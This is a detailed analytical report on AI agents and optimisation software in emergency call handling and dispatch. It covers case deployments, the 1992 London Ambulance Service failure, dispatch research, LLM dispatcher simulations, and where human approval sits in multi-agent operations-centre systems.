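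Motorola Solutions, a large supplier of police radios and dispatch software, bought Hyper in April 2026 for an undisclosed sum. Its account of the San Diego project, Motorola Solutions' *How SDSO is using AI to deflect 71% of non-emergency calls*, differs from the sheriff's office's on nearly every figure:

| | Sheriff's office, in press reports | Motorola Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Six months of testing | Five weeks to deploy |
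| Running day and night | March 2026 launch | February 2026 |
| Non-emergency calls a year | Nearly 400,000 | 250,000 in one place, 350,000 in another |
| Calls kept away from dispatchers | Almost 20% after a week, later "up to 20%" | 71% |

The timelines may differ because five weeks covers installing the software and six months covers learning to trust it. The gap between 20% and 71% is harder to explain. The company does not define "deflection", and may be counting calls that its agent passed to other offices or to staff working from home, or using a later period. BetaKit's *Motorola acquires AI-based 911 call screening startup Hyper* reports another company claim, that Hyper resolves up to 75% of non-emergency calls. The 20% figure is safer because the sheriff's office has less reason to exaggerate than the seller, though the office was also measuring its own project.

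The evidence on waiting times is encouraging but limited. On one Tuesday shortly after the launch, non-emergency callers who still needed a dispatcher waited 128 seconds on average, 39% less than the 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier. Rowley later told Police1 that waits had halved, but said the office was still collecting data.

The agent cost about $50,000 to set up and costs $150,000 a year to run. If it keeps 20% of 400,000 calls away from dispatchers, the running cost is a little under $2 for each of those calls. A county might well find that reasonable even if the 71% figure is wrong.

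### Sparks and Westcomm

Police1 also describes a smaller deployment in Sparks, Nevada, where each dispatcher answers the public while working a radio channel. The police department's agent, from the company Desk Officer, answers every call to the non-emergency line. It is allowed to answer questions and transfer callers to other departments on its own, and it sends urgent calls to a 911 dispatcher. The dispatchers helped write the transfer rules, which the department tested for four months.

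In its first two weeks, the agent handled about 1,500 calls, or 25% of non-emergency calls, and spent 50 hours talking, an average of two minutes a call. The report names no outside evaluator, so the count presumably comes from the department or its supplier. The 25% also seems inconsistent with the department's other figures. Sparks received 160,000 calls in 2025, 71% of them non-emergencies, or about 4,400 non-emergency calls in a typical fortnight. The agent's 1,500 calls would be about a third of that. Either the fortnight was unusually busy or the 25% is a share of all calls.

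Dispatchers in Sparks now answer far fewer robocalls, so some of the 1,500 calls may have been robocalls. Handling these for dispatchers is useful, but much easier than resolving a resident's problem. The department has not yet reported whether the agent sent people to the right place, though it plans to monitor this.

Westcomm, a regional dispatch centre in Chicopee, Massachusetts, has no results yet from its AI agent. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reported in late August that the centre was about to introduce the agent in phases. The minutes of the centre's operations committee (Westcomm, 2026) are still useful because they record what officials asked before accepting the idea.

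The agent, from a company called Prepared, will handle routine matters such as gun licence enquiries, noise complaints and power cuts, with different rules for each town. It will immediately transfer medical calls, fires and threats to a person, along with callers who become frustrated, ask for a person or are repeatedly misunderstood. Committee members asked how its calls would get into the official record. The agent will connect to the centre's new CAD, but staff will have the new task of copying transcripts into the older system by hand.

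The committee also discussed whether a call handled entirely by AI should count towards members' assessments, presumably their shares of the centre's costs. Counting it would charge towns for calls that no dispatcher answered, but leaving it out would make it harder to see how much of the work the agent does.

### Agents with a narrower job

Arlington County, Virginia, gives its agent less freedom. Kane, an operations manager there, explains in *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* how the county built it with Amazon's cloud software. For about 30 days, the system only asked callers why they were calling. Staff grouped the answers by meaning and wrote a fixed workflow for each common reason.

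If a caller now mentions a fallen tree, the agent asks whether the call is about a storm. If the caller says yes, the agent offers to text a link to the county's reporting page, sends it, thanks the caller and hangs up. A caller who says no goes to a call-taker, and callers can opt out at several points. Asking for confirmation is a simple way to catch misunderstandings, but it only works if the caller listens to the question.

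Kane reports 74,601 workflow interactions between May 2024 and February 2025, about 285 a day. He also found 22,167 fewer administrative calls in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022. The agent probably didn't cause the whole drop, because the county had also hired a contractor to take notifications of private tows. Staff entered 19,318 of those in 2022, so half a year's worth could account for more than 9,000 of the drop. Kane counts diverted calls but does not report how many callers got what they needed, or whether any had an emergency.

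The British system for 101, the police non-emergency number, also asks callers to confirm why they are calling. *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time*, a government announcement of August 2026, puts misdirected calls at about four million of the 20 million made each year. The software matches the caller's reason to a list, states how it has understood the call, and redirects it only if the caller accepts. It asks extra safeguarding questions when the reason is broad and passes doubtful calls to the police.

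Fifteen police forces have tried AI agents that answer and resolve calls. The government reports that calls were successfully diverted and promises that safeguards will prevent accidental diversions, but it gives no error rate. LBC's *More police calls to be answered by AI chatbots* lists calls from the pilots, including one about a lost umbrella and another from someone who wanted a lift. These are easy cases, but the system also redirects noise complaints, and a complaint about shouting next door may be the only report anyone makes of an assault.

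New Orleans has gone a step further by putting an agent on 911 itself. *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (Tyler, 2026) says the agent is for surges, when dozens of people ring about the same crash or fire. It offers information or updates to callers who confirm they are ringing about that incident and sends the rest to a person. The local communications district was still testing the tool in July and said that AI would not handle emergency calls. The district's copy of the article is marked "Original Version", so the newspaper may have revised it since.

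The design could keep a line free for someone with a different emergency, but it depends on the assumption that the fortieth call about a crash adds nothing. Chen and colleagues found that later callers in Nashville often supplied details that earlier ones had left out, and concluded that cutting such calls short would be wrong. The fortieth caller might be the one who can see a child in the back seat. Asking "Has anyone seen something new?" before giving the update would take the agent little time and might bring out that detail.

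### Complaints, delays and a system that failed

San Diego County had already tried to automate its non-emergency line and given up. According to Motorola Solutions, which sells the replacement, the earlier system matched keywords, took "fireworks" to mean a fire, and frustrated staff. By that account, the system's fixed rules failed on open-ended speech.

Most other complaints are about how agencies introduced the agents, not calls that went wrong. In Hamilton County, Ohio, the dispatchers' union sent a cease-and-desist letter, arguing that the county could not bring in an agent from Aurelian without bargaining. The county put the plan on hold in July 2026, according to WCPO's *Hamilton County Emergency Communications Center's proposed AI system on hold*. In the city of San Diego, which has a separate agent from Invictus, advocates warned that the contract could violate callers' privacy,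 according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). At the county sheriff's office, some dispatchers thought they needed the agent's permission to send a deputy. Rowley admitted that he should have explained it better.

Hebert said that a few callers became frustrated when they realised they were talking to a machine, while others thanked it. Callers can ask for a dispatcher, but they then join the queue. Tyler also notes the risk that speech recognition will fail people with strong accents. The British government says it has tested for this but gives no figures. Such failures would be unfair even if the software worked well on average, because the callers whose speech it recognises least accurately would wait longest or be sent to the wrong place.

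None of these accounts describes an agent closing a call about a real emergency, but that is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Before San Diego County introduced the agent, its managers could not see calls that hadn't created a CAD incident, and a wrongly closed call doesn't create one. If the caller rings 911 a few minutes later, the centre will record a new emergency with no visible link to the first call.

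### How many emergencies an agent might miss

Suppose a centre receives 1,500 non-emergency calls a day, a little fewer than the 1,650 or so that Phoenix New Times reported for Phoenix, and that 1% of them, or 15, are really emergencies. An agent that recognises 95% of those emergencies would miss 0.75 a day, or about 274 a year. Both percentages are assumptions, because the agencies above have published no such rates.

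If the agent wrongly treats 5% of the other 1,485 calls as emergencies, staff will receive about 74 unnecessary transfers a day. San Diego County's operators answer roughly 820 calls to 911 daily, so an extra 74 would add 9% to the emergency queue. Only about one in six escalated calls would be a real emergency, close to the proportion among the Copenhagen cardiac arrest alerts. But a false transfer is easier to handle than a false alert, because the dispatcher can ask the caller what is wrong.

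The number of missed emergencies depends heavily on the two rates that nobody has published:

| Calls that are emergencies | Missed a year if the agent catches 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 274 | 137 | 27 |
| 1% | 548 | 274 | 55 |
| 2% | 1,095 | 548 | 110 |

An agent that doesn't recognise an emergency may still pass the call to the ordinary queue, where a person will pick it up late. The worst outcome is that the agent resolves the call itself. If it resolves 20% of all calls and the 274 missed emergencies are spread evenly across resolved and transferred calls, about 55 a year will end without any person hearing them. At a 71% resolution rate, the figure is about 194. An even spread is unlikely, since someone describing chest pain seldom sounds like someone asking about a towed car. Even so, vendors advertise the share of calls resolved as a benefit, though no member of staff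 can notice a mistake in those calls.

### Compared with waiting for a person

These misses need to be weighed against the delays callers often face when people answer the line. In Los Angeles, non-emergency callers waited about 3 minutes 40 seconds on average in 2024, and the city answered only 57% of 911 calls within the state's 15-second standard, according to Hoodline (2026), which cites a council motion. Phoenix's vice mayor said that many residents gave up before anyone answered, but she gave no number (City of Phoenix, *Vice Mayor Ann O'Brien Leads Charge to Modernize Public Safety*).

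If the same 15 emergencies a day were queued for a person, callers would wait an average of 211 seconds, based on San Diego County's earlier hold time, before anyone learned what was wrong. An agent that answers immediately could identify 14 of the 15 within perhaps half a minute. The three minutes saved could decide whether a patient in cardiac arrest lives, so an agent with a 5% miss rate could still do more good than harm.

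Abandoned calls strengthen the case for the agent. If one in ten emergency callers hung up while waiting, the centre would lose 1.5 a day, or about 548 a year, twice as many as the agent misses. If 5% hung up, the centre would lose as many as the agent misses. People also misjudge calls they do answer. The Copenhagen dispatchers misjudged about a quarter of cardiac arrests.

A caller who gives up after four minutes on hold knows that no help is coming and may dial 911 or ask a neighbour, but one whose call the agent wrongly resolves with a friendly answer and a link may believe the matter is being handled. A wrongly resolved emergency call could therefore do more harm than an abandoned one, and counting them as equal overstates the agent's performance.

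Centres have options other than the old queue. San Diego County is training ten people to take non-emergency calls from home, and Hebert expects nearly half of those calls to bypass the 911 dispatchers once the team is working alongside the agent. A centre could also use an agent only to move urgent callers up the queue. This would save less staff time, but a person would still speak to every caller.

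A centre can measure its own miss rate. Staff could listen to a random sample of the calls that the agent resolved, and check how many were followed by a 911 call from the same number within an hour. They could also stage emergency calls, including vague ones like the snoring father. If the agent caught all of 60 staged calls, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. It would have to catch all of 300 for the centre to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 1%. Even then, the result would apply only to emergencies like those staged.

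## Choosing and sending responders

San Diego County's voice agent can answer a call and move the caller up the queue, but it does not send deputies. Sending a crew differs from answering a call because crews are scarce. An ambulance on its way to one address can't go to another, so sending it can affect how long somebody else waits. Software has helped dispatchers choose which crew to send for decades. In October 1992, the London Ambulance Service switched overnight to relying on software for nearly all of these choices, and by the following afternoon people were choosing the ambulances again.

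### London, October 1992

The London service was then the largest in the world, with 305 emergency ambulances and 1,300 to 1,600 emergency calls a day. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes the paper-based system it had used. A call-taker wrote the details on a form and found the address in a map book. A conveyor belt carried the form to a colleague, who looked for duplicates and passed it to the allocator for that part of the city. The allocator chose an ambulance using notes on each vehicle's position and status. A dispatcher then telephoned the ambulance station or had a radio operator call the crew. National standards allowed three minutes for all of this.

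The service's managers wanted a computer to propose the ambulance for most calls, leaving only the most complex ones to specialist allocators. No other British emergency service had gone that far. If the software found an ambulance within 11 minutes of the incident, the call-taker could accept the proposal and send the crew. An allocator had to consider the case only if no ambulance was that close.

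The software was still formally advisory because a call-taker accepted each proposal, but the call-taker had little information to judge it by. In the months before 26 October, other staff had used printed copies of the calls to correct the vehicle records and overrule bad proposals. At 7 a.m. that day, the managers removed most of what had allowed those staff to check. They abolished the paper records and the boxes in which allocators kept their notes on each vehicle. They also merged three divisions into one covering all of London, moved allocators away from the radio operators they had worked beside, and decided to use only the allocations that the computer proposed.

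The software needed almost perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. It relied on location equipment in the vehicles and on buttons that crews pressed when they set off, arrived and finished. Some messages disappeared in radio black spots, and others got stuck when a whole shift logged on at once. Crews under pressure forgot to press a button, or took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. In earlier trials, an error in a formula had made the system fail to identify every 53rd vehicle in the fleet.

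Early that morning there were few calls, and staff could keep up with the errors. As calls increased, the errors began to cause more errors:

- With wrong positions, the software sent two ambulances to one incident or passed over the nearest one. This left fewer ambulances for later calls, so they came from farther away, and the software took longer to work out the longer journeys.
- Each inconsistency produced a message asking staff to sort it out. Unanswered messages produced further messages, the queue slowed the computer, and older messages scrolled off the top of the screen. At one stage staff cleared the queue to speed things up, which probably left more incidents without an ambulance.
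- People whose ambulance had not come rang again. There were too few call-takers, and the average time a call rang before anyone answered peaked at about ten minutes.

Crews were arriving late at the wrong jobs and facing angry relatives. The inquiry team thought the crews' frustration may have made them less careful when pressing the buttons, which would have made the computer's information even worse.

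Two days after the system went live, the health secretary, Virginia Bottomley, told Parliament that "exceptional circumstances" had caused the breakdown, according to Hansard (1992). The inquiry's figures contradict this. The service carried fewer patients on each of the two days than on an average day that October. Excluding the unusual number of repeat calls, call volume was only 6% above average. The computer had not crashed either. The inquiry team concluded that it had largely done what its designers intended, and that the design had fatal flaws.

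On the afternoon of 27 October, staff went back to choosing ambulances themselves but kept the computerised call-taking. This arrangement worked reasonably well for a week, until the system froze shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November. A programmer had left in code that used up a little of the server's memory each time an ambulance went out, and after three weeks the memory ran out. The standby server did not take over because the supplier had never set it up for this partly manual way of working. Staff checked the voice recordings to make sure they had lost no calls, and returned to paper. By February 1993 no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death, although some news stories had blamed deaths on the October failure.

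The inquiry team still thought the basic idea was sound, and advised the service to take up to four years to introduce it. The service should start with computerised call-taking and printed incident details, then give allocators reliable vehicle positions so they could choose vehicles themselves. It should try out the computer's proposals only after that, and at first purely as suggestions. Call-takers should send crews on a proposal only when everyone had complete confidence in the proposals and the ambulance was within about ten minutes.

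This advice treats the approval step as much less important than the information the approver has. London's call-takers had an approval step on 26 October, and it caught very few errors. Until then, allocators and radio operators had protected patients by tracking the fleet themselves, so they could see when the computer's information was wrong.

### What software selects and announces today

CAD systems now routinely recommend units, as London's was meant to do. The incident type determines what kind of help to send. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento, 2026) describes two widely used sets of scripted questions that sort medical calls into 30 to 40 main complaints, each with 4 to 17 subtypes. The subtype determines the urgency and the skills the crew needs. CAD then leaves out units that are busy or lack the right equipment,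 estimates how long each of the others would take to arrive, and normally lists the quickest first.

Emergency services usually send the nearest free unit. *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services*, a review of the research, calls this rule intuitive and widespread among both ambulance services and researchers. *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* (2025) uses it as a benchmark to represent current industry practice. Fire departments typically do the same with fire engines (Usanov, van de Ven and van der Mei, 2019).

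Some CAD systems can also assign the unit at the top of the list without waiting for a dispatcher. An agency might allow this for a suspected cardiac arrest if the address is confirmed and an ambulance is free within a few minutes. The dispatcher sees the assignment and can change it. This counts as action under the test of prior agreement, even though the system only follows fixed rules.

Automation is also common after units have been assigned. In many fire services, a dispatcher once had to read the details aloud to one station after another. Station-alerting software now converts the units, incident type and address in the incident record to speech, plays it in several stations at once and switches on the lights. This saves the dispatcher perhaps half a minute and lets them stay with the caller or the radio. However, the software repeats any error in the record, such as a wrong house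 number, and may mispronounce an unusual street name. Crews therefore usually get the text as well, on a printout or a screen in the vehicle.

Later information can reach the crew in the same way. If the call-taker types that the father's front door is locked, CAD can show the note in the ambulance without anyone repeating it by radio. A simple link sends every note, so the crew have to find the important one while driving. Software that tries to send only the important notes could easily leave out the locked door, because "front door locked" doesn't sound medical.

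London provides some evidence that a service can lose useful information when it replaces speech with data. On 26 October, managers told staff to keep radio conversation to a minimum, and more assignments reached crews as data. But the inquiry team found that this brought no benefit, because without conversation nobody corrected the wrong and duplicate assignments. For a later stage, the team proposed that radio operators read assignments out on an open channel, so that a crew about to finish nearby could offer to go instead. If an automatic message goes to only one vehicle, other crews can't make that offer, and a better-placed crew may be missed unless the software already has accurate information about them.

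### The cost of leaving an area uncovered

Dispatchers like the nearest-unit rule because they can explain it and check it at a glance. It gives the current caller the shortest wait, but operations researchers had shown by 1972 that it is not always best for everyone, because it doesn't account for the gap in coverage that the departing unit leaves.

Suppose two ambulances are free. Unit A is 4 minutes from the present caller and unit B is 6 minutes away. There is a 50% chance of a second call before either could return, from a place that A could reach in 4 minutes and B in 12. If the dispatcher sends A, the expected total response time is 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 10 minutes. If she sends B, it is 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8 minutes. Sending B gives the lower expected total, but the present caller waits 2 minutes longer because of a second call that may not happen.

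The answer depends on how likely the second call is. With probability p, sending A costs 4 + 12p and sending B costs 6 + 4p, so B is the better choice whenever p is above 0.25. It also depends on what the agency is trying to achieve:

| What the agency counts | Send A | Send B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present caller's wait, in minutes | 4 | 6 | A |
| Expected total minutes | 10 | 8 | B |
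| Expected arrivals later than 5 minutes | 0.5 | 1 | A |
| Expected arrivals later than 8 minutes | 0.5 | 0 | B |
| Expected total minutes, with the present caller's counted four times | 22 | 26 | A |

Choosing between the rows requires a value judgement that no calculation can settle. The last row might suit a cardiac arrest when the next call is likely to be for a sprained ankle. In this example, the agency should send A if it values a minute of the present caller's time at more than twice a minute of the next caller's. Whoever sets that ratio is making policy, even if it appears only as a number in a configuration file.

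Getting the better total also depends on accurate data. If the screen shows B as 6 minutes away when it is really 9, sending B costs 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 11 minutes, which is worse than sending A. A dispatcher who knows the roads might notice the wrong journey time, but she could hardly tell that the probability of a second call should have been 0.2 instead of 0.5. An agency that switches from sending the nearest unit to sending the one with the best expected total therefore makes each recommendation harder for its staff to check.

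### Calculating the future cost

Real fleets have dozens of units and an endless sequence of calls. Researchers usually treat dispatching as a sequential decision problem, often a Markov decision process, in which the model considers where every unit is and whether it is free. For each unit that could go, it adds two quantities:

cost of sending a unit = cost of this response + expected cost of later responses with that unit away

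The nearest-unit rule uses only the first. The second is difficult because there are so many possible situations. Thirty ambulances, each either free or busy, can be in more than a billion combinations, even before accounting for their positions.

Hua and Zaman (2020), in *Optimal Dispatch in Emergency Service System via Reinforcement Learning*, made the problem smaller by describing the fleet only just after each dispatch, and showed that the smaller problem is mathematically equivalent to the full one. Their program used reinforcement learning to estimate the later effects of each dispatch, revising each estimate in light of what followed. In numerical experiments, it did better than a rule based only on the current call.

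Scoring how well prepared each area is takes less computation. Guigues and colleagues describe a 2007 measure that divides one by each nearby ambulance's travel time, adds up the weighted results, and divides the sum by the area's demand. An area with a demand of 2 and two equally weighted ambulances 5 and 10 minutes away scores (1/5 + 1/10) ÷ 2, or 0.15. If the nearer ambulance leaves, the score drops to 0.05. The method sends the nearest ambulance to the most urgent calls. For other calls, it picks one that can arrive within a set time and whose departure does the least harm to the worst-prepared area.

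Their method combines the present response, a penalty for leaving callers in a queue, and a new measure of preparedness. An agency can choose how much weight to give preparedness relative to the present response. The advance calculation takes about four days for a fleet of 16 ambulances, but the computer then makes each decision in a few thousandths of a second. The recommendation would be on the dispatcher's screen before she had finished reading the address, so speed is no reason to leave her out of the decision.

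### What the tests found

Guigues and colleagues compared their method with nine others in a simulation based on about two years of emergency calls in Rio de Janeiro. It usually had the best average score on their chosen measure, and its response times were among the shortest. It did less well when ambulances were very scarce. Its preparedness calculation assumes that each station mostly serves its own area, which stops being true when ambulances have to cross the city. No method was consistently best in those conditions, although that is when a service is most likely to hope that software will help. The researchers say that the real problem then is the shortage of ambulances.

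The paper's cost measure has substantial policy choices built into it. A minute's delay counts four times as much for a high-priority call as for a low-priority one. Sending a basic ambulance when an advanced crew is preferred adds a penalty of 6,000. If the units are seconds, as the paper's response targets suggest, that penalty equals 25 minutes of delay for a high-priority patient. Leaving aside coverage, the model would then choose an advanced crew 29 minutes away over a basic one 5 minutes away.

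This would be disastrous for a cardiac arrest, where the researchers note that speed matters more than advanced skills. The penalties are only test values, and a service could choose others. But a dispatcher who saw a distant crew at the top of the list could not tell whether the software had found a good choice that wasn't obvious or someone had set a penalty too high.

Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei (2016), in *Dynamic ambulance dispatching*, simulated a large Dutch region and designed a rule to reduce the share of ambulances arriving after a time limit. Compared with sending the nearest ambulance, the rule cut late arrivals by 18% but made the average response 37% longer. Both results follow from the choice of target. If the limit is 15 minutes, an arrival after 14 minutes counts as a success, just like one after 4, so the rule can accept a ten-minute delay to keep other areas covered.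 A patient who has stopped breathing cannot wait those extra ten minutes. The researchers do not claim that services should prefer their rule.

Another Dutch experiment, *Benchmarking online dispatch algorithms for Emergency Medical Services* (Jagtenberg, van den Berg and van der Mei, 2017), estimated how much dispatching could improve by comparing dispatch rules with a plan made in full knowledge of every future call. Sending the nearest ambulance produced about 2.7 times as many late arrivals as the perfect plan. A better rule produced about 1.9 times as many, or roughly 30% fewer than sending the nearest ambulance. No real service can match the perfect plan, because nobody knows where the next call will come from.

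A reasonable compromise is to send the nearest ambulance to anyone in serious danger and consider coverage only for other patients. Optimisation produced a similar policy in *Two-Tiered Ambulance Dispatch and Redeployment considering Patient Severity Classification Errors*. The policy passed over the nearest suitable ambulance for high-risk patients in less than a tenth of cases, while distance affected its choices less for low-risk patients. This compromise shifts much of the risk to call classification. If the form describes the father in the kitchen as "asleep, snoring", the software may send him an ambulance from farther away to preserve coverage.

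All these tests were computer simulations. The closest thing to field evidence is the live Swedish trial, but it tested how to choose which waiting patient gets a freed ambulance, not which ambulance to send to a patient. Simulations also tend to leave out the effect on staff. In London, the software sent whichever ambulance seemed nearest, so crews drifted far from their home stations into districts they did not know, and had a long drive back at the end of a shift. The inquiry team listed this among the reasons crews came to resent the system.

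### Language models in the dispatcher's seat

Optimisation software needs someone to report what has happened. Researchers have recently tested whether language models can do this too, from the first question to the request for help. In *DispatchMAS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) generated 100 emergency calls in which one language model played the caller and another played the dispatcher.

Each call began with a patient profile drawn from hospital records. A model chose a suitable caller from six kinds, such as a bystander, a relative or someone who speaks another language, and wrote a background story. At every turn of the conversation, software classified the call as one of 32 medical complaints or flagged that there was not yet enough information. It then gave the dispatcher model the matching protocol, which the model used to ask questions and give first-aid instructions.

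The dispatcher model could also contact the police, the fire service or other agencies. Another language model simulated these agencies by writing their replies.

Four physicians judged the results. All four read the same 20 calls, and each read a share of the others. In their view, the dispatcher model contacted the correct other services in 94% of cases, told the caller to ring back if necessary in 97%, and gave advice in 91%. They mostly rated the advice and the relevance of the questions 4 or 5 out of 5. They rated the number of questions lower, giving it a 3 in 37% of cases.

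Li and colleagues report substantial agreement among the physicians overall, but the physicians' ratings differed significantly on two items. One of these, whether the model had contacted the right services, is the item closest to dispatching, so the 94% depends partly on who was judging. The judges were all physicians, who know what a patient needs but not necessarily how a dispatch centre works. The researchers say a later evaluation should include paramedics and dispatchers.

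The simulated caller was probably easier to understand than a real one. Both models drew on the same medical reference material and the same five transcripts of real 911 calls, so the caller's descriptions may have matched the dispatcher's categories unusually well. The conversations had no background noise, and the only panic was what a model could write into the text. The reported average response time of 1.8 seconds for life-threatening calls was calculated from the number of utterances and does not measure how fast the software would answer a person. The system sometimes asked too many questions or settled on the wrong complaint too early, and either mistake could delay help for a real caller.

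These scores therefore can't validate live dispatch. The experiment had no fleet, so the model never had to choose between two ambulances, deal with a crew who had forgotten to report that they were free, or leave one district uncovered to help another. London's system failed on these matters, but it would have done well in a test where vehicle positions were always accurate and agencies always answered. Li and colleagues propose using their system to train dispatchers and test protocols, which fits the evidence much better than live dispatch, and as a foundation for decision support. They suggest a controlled trial with professional dispatchers as the next step.

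*DispatchRAG* (2026) tested AI systems on 500 video clips of traffic accidents instead of telephone calls. Researchers compared the systems' decisions with prepared answers about which units to send, how urgent the case was and how to handle transport. Urgency had four levels, and an answer one level off earned two-thirds of the credit whether it was too high or too low. Since underestimating an injury is usually worse than overestimating it, the researchers also counted the two errors separately. They measured needless ambulances too, because a system could catch every case that needs an ambulance by sending one to every accident. A panel of three other AI models judged the written instructions. Agreement with the prepared answers can expose a poor system, but a good score shows only that the AI matched those answers.

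### Drones and volunteers

Sending a drone is a smaller decision than sending a crew, because a drone carries nobody and a wasted flight costs little. Police in Chula Vista, California, began flying drones to emergency calls in 2018, and other American departments have followed. The drone waits on a roof, often in a box that charges it. A pilot reads the incident in CAD or listens to the call, and launches the drone if they think a view from above would help. The video often arrives before the first patrol car. In western Sweden, drones have also carried defibrillators to people with suspected cardiac arrests.

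American aviation rules make a remote pilot responsible for each drone flight. A dispatcher, a supervisor or an officer on the road may request the flight, but the pilot has to decide whether the weather and airspace allow it. Flying now takes little human skill because the drone can take off and travel to a set of coordinates by itself. Manufacturers also offer links that let a CAD incident or a gunshot sensor start the process.

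With such a link, who authorises the launch depends on what happens when nobody intervenes. If the drone prepares for take-off and waits for the pilot, a person still authorises the launch. If it takes off and the pilot can only call it back, the software has acted, and the real authorisation came from whoever wrote the launch rule. A mistaken launch mainly wastes battery charge and records private property unnecessarily. A mistake is more serious when a dispatcher uses the video to cancel a patrol car, because an overhead camera can't see into a house.

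Software could also send volunteers to cardiac arrests fairly cheaply. Copenhagen's dispatchers alerted them in only 57% of suitable cases, but alerting every volunteer every time would tire them out. *Learning to dispatch volunteers to out-of-hospital cardiac arrests* uses a simulation of Auckland to look for a policy in between. In its mathematical model, the best policy stops sending alerts once a volunteer accepts. Until then, whether to alert another depends on how far away the closest remaining volunteers are. The full calculation would take too long during a real arrest, so the researchers use a simple decision tree to select from rules prepared beforehand. An ambulance would normally be on its way as well, so a poor choice of volunteer would not leave the patient without help.

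### Sending a crew without approval

According to public descriptions, the AI agents in San Diego County, Sparks, Chicopee and Arlington County have no authority to send a human crew. They answer calls, give information, transfer callers or take details, and a dispatcher sends the responders. The British 101 system and the New Orleans tool for surges in 911 calls do not send crews either. No AI agent in these deployments is confirmed to have sent people on its own, but the deployments are far too few to establish that it happens nowhere. Agencies seldom publish how they have configured their CAD, and a centre could allow an agent to send crews without announcing it.

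It could also happen without a deliberate decision. Suppose an agency lets an AI agent open incidents and set their type and priority, which sounds like clerical work. Its CAD already has a rule that assigns the nearest ambulance to every incident of the highest priority. Each part may have seemed acceptable when the agency approved it, but together they send an ambulance based on an AI's interpretation of a caller's words, without any person agreeing to it.

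Letting software send an ambulance might be a good arrangement for some calls, because the dispatcher can call it back if the patient turns out to be asleep. It works less well when an unnecessary dispatch takes the last free ambulance from a district, or when the software makes such mistakes faster than staff can reverse them.

An agency can check whether its AI agent needs a dispatcher's approval to alert crews by running a test call with the agent, CAD and station alerting all connected. Crews are warned beforehand, and dispatchers take no action during the test. If the alert still sounds in the station, the agent can alert crews without approval, even if everyone believed approval was required.

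## Plans, resource requests and public warnings in operations centres

An AI agent in an operations centre mostly produces documents. A draft plan or a request for twenty pumps has no effect by itself, so whether the agent has acted depends on where the document goes next. Staff can correct a wrong situation report an hour later, and a supplier can turn a lorry round, but nobody can take back an evacuation warning that a million people have already read.

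### From incoming reports to a plan

Suppose a river is rising through a county with two towns on it. Reports reach the operations centre from police officers, road crews, river gauges, hospitals and residents with phones. In a typical agent system, one agent (often called the orchestrator) receives all of this and passes it to specialised agents:

1. An intake agent turns each report into an entry with a place, a time and a source. It has to work out whether two reports of "water over the bridge" concern one bridge or two.
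2. A situation agent updates the shared map and summary, which emergency managers call the common operating picture. It should flag conflicts, such as two agencies' different lists of closed roads.
3. A planning agent looks up the county's flood plan and drafts courses of action. It might suggest evacuating the caravan park now, or protecting the electricity substation first and evacuating when the river reaches four metres.
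4. A logistics agent compares what the plan needs with what the county has, and prepares requests for the rest.
5. A tasking agent divides the chosen plan into jobs, such as closing the bridge by six o'clock, and assigns them.

Developers often have the planning agent search the doctrine as needed, so the county can change the agent's advice by replacing a document. The agent may still find last year's version, or apply a passage about river floods to a burst dam.

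Each output starts as a draft and becomes an action at a different point:

| Output | It is a draft while | It is an action once |
|---|---|---|
| Situation report | Only the centre's planning staff can see it | It appears on a map or in a report that other agencies use |
| Course of action | It waits for the official in charge | Agencies receive it as an instruction |
| Resource request | It waits for the logistics staff | The state or a supplier receives it and may commit stock |
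| Task assignment | It waits for a supervisor | The crew's screen shows it |
| Public warning | It sits in the alerting software | Phones, sirens or broadcasters receive it |

The situation report is probably the easiest of these to release by accident, because it is meant to be shared. A centre may require approval for every plan but let the map update automatically, without regarding the updates as decisions. If the map wrongly shows a bridge as open, an ambulance service may route vehicles over it without seeing any plan.

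Errors also accumulate along the chain. If each of the five agents handles an item correctly 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five will be right about 77% of the time. In practice the errors are linked, which makes them harder to notice. If an agent recorded a bridge in the wrong place, the same error would appear on the map, in the plan and in the request for barriers, so a manager who compared the three would find no discrepancy.

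Two towns may request the same twelve pumps from the state, and each may ask for a few extra in case the state sends fewer than requested. People already do this, but the time it takes to prepare a request limits how many they make. An agent that can fill in a form in seconds removes that limit. If it also submits the forms, the state could commit pumps to a town that doesn't need them while another town floods.

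### C2AI in its developer's account

Leidos, an American defence and technology contractor, is building a system of this kind, called C2AI (command-and-control AI), with the chip company NVIDIA. SustainabilityHQ's *Agentic AI Aims to Cut Down Emergency Response Time When Disasters Strike* reproduces Leidos's own description of the system's use in an imagined gas explosion.

One agent transcribes emergency calls as they come in and monitors the responders' radio traffic. An orchestration agent sends the transcripts to a third agent, which writes incident reports with locations, injuries and their severity, and shows them to the 911 operators in a chat window. Other agents monitor the city's cameras, describe what they detect and colour-code it by severity on the operations centre's screens.

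A planning agent for the ambulance service tracks the available vehicles and the condition of the injured. It looks up procedures from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) or the local agency, proposes what to send, and prompts the commander to "Affirm plan or provide input for revision."

The commander therefore approves the response plan, but the account describes no such check on the information sent to responders. Firefighters on their way to the explosion see an update about the blaze in the Team Awareness Kit (TAK), a mapping and messaging application that Leidos helped to develop. Leidos also intends all responders to see transcripts and map updates in TAK. On this description, the system only recommends sending the fire engine, but it posts the update itself.

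The update could matter as much as the plan. A camera agent first reports no visible signs of fire in the damaged building, but embers appear within seconds. A crew that had read only the first message might arrive expecting no fire. TAK already has 70,000 military, federal, state and local users, according to SustainabilityHQ, so the agents would have an existing channel for spreading mistakes as well as useful warnings.

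In this story, the planning agent suggests adding one fire truck, but the commander expects the fire to grow, orders another engine and a ladder truck, and is soon proved right. Leidos presumably wrote the scene to show people and AI working well together, but it also shows how much the approval step demands of the commander, who has to notice what is missing from a sensible-looking plan, which is harder than spotting a mistake in it.

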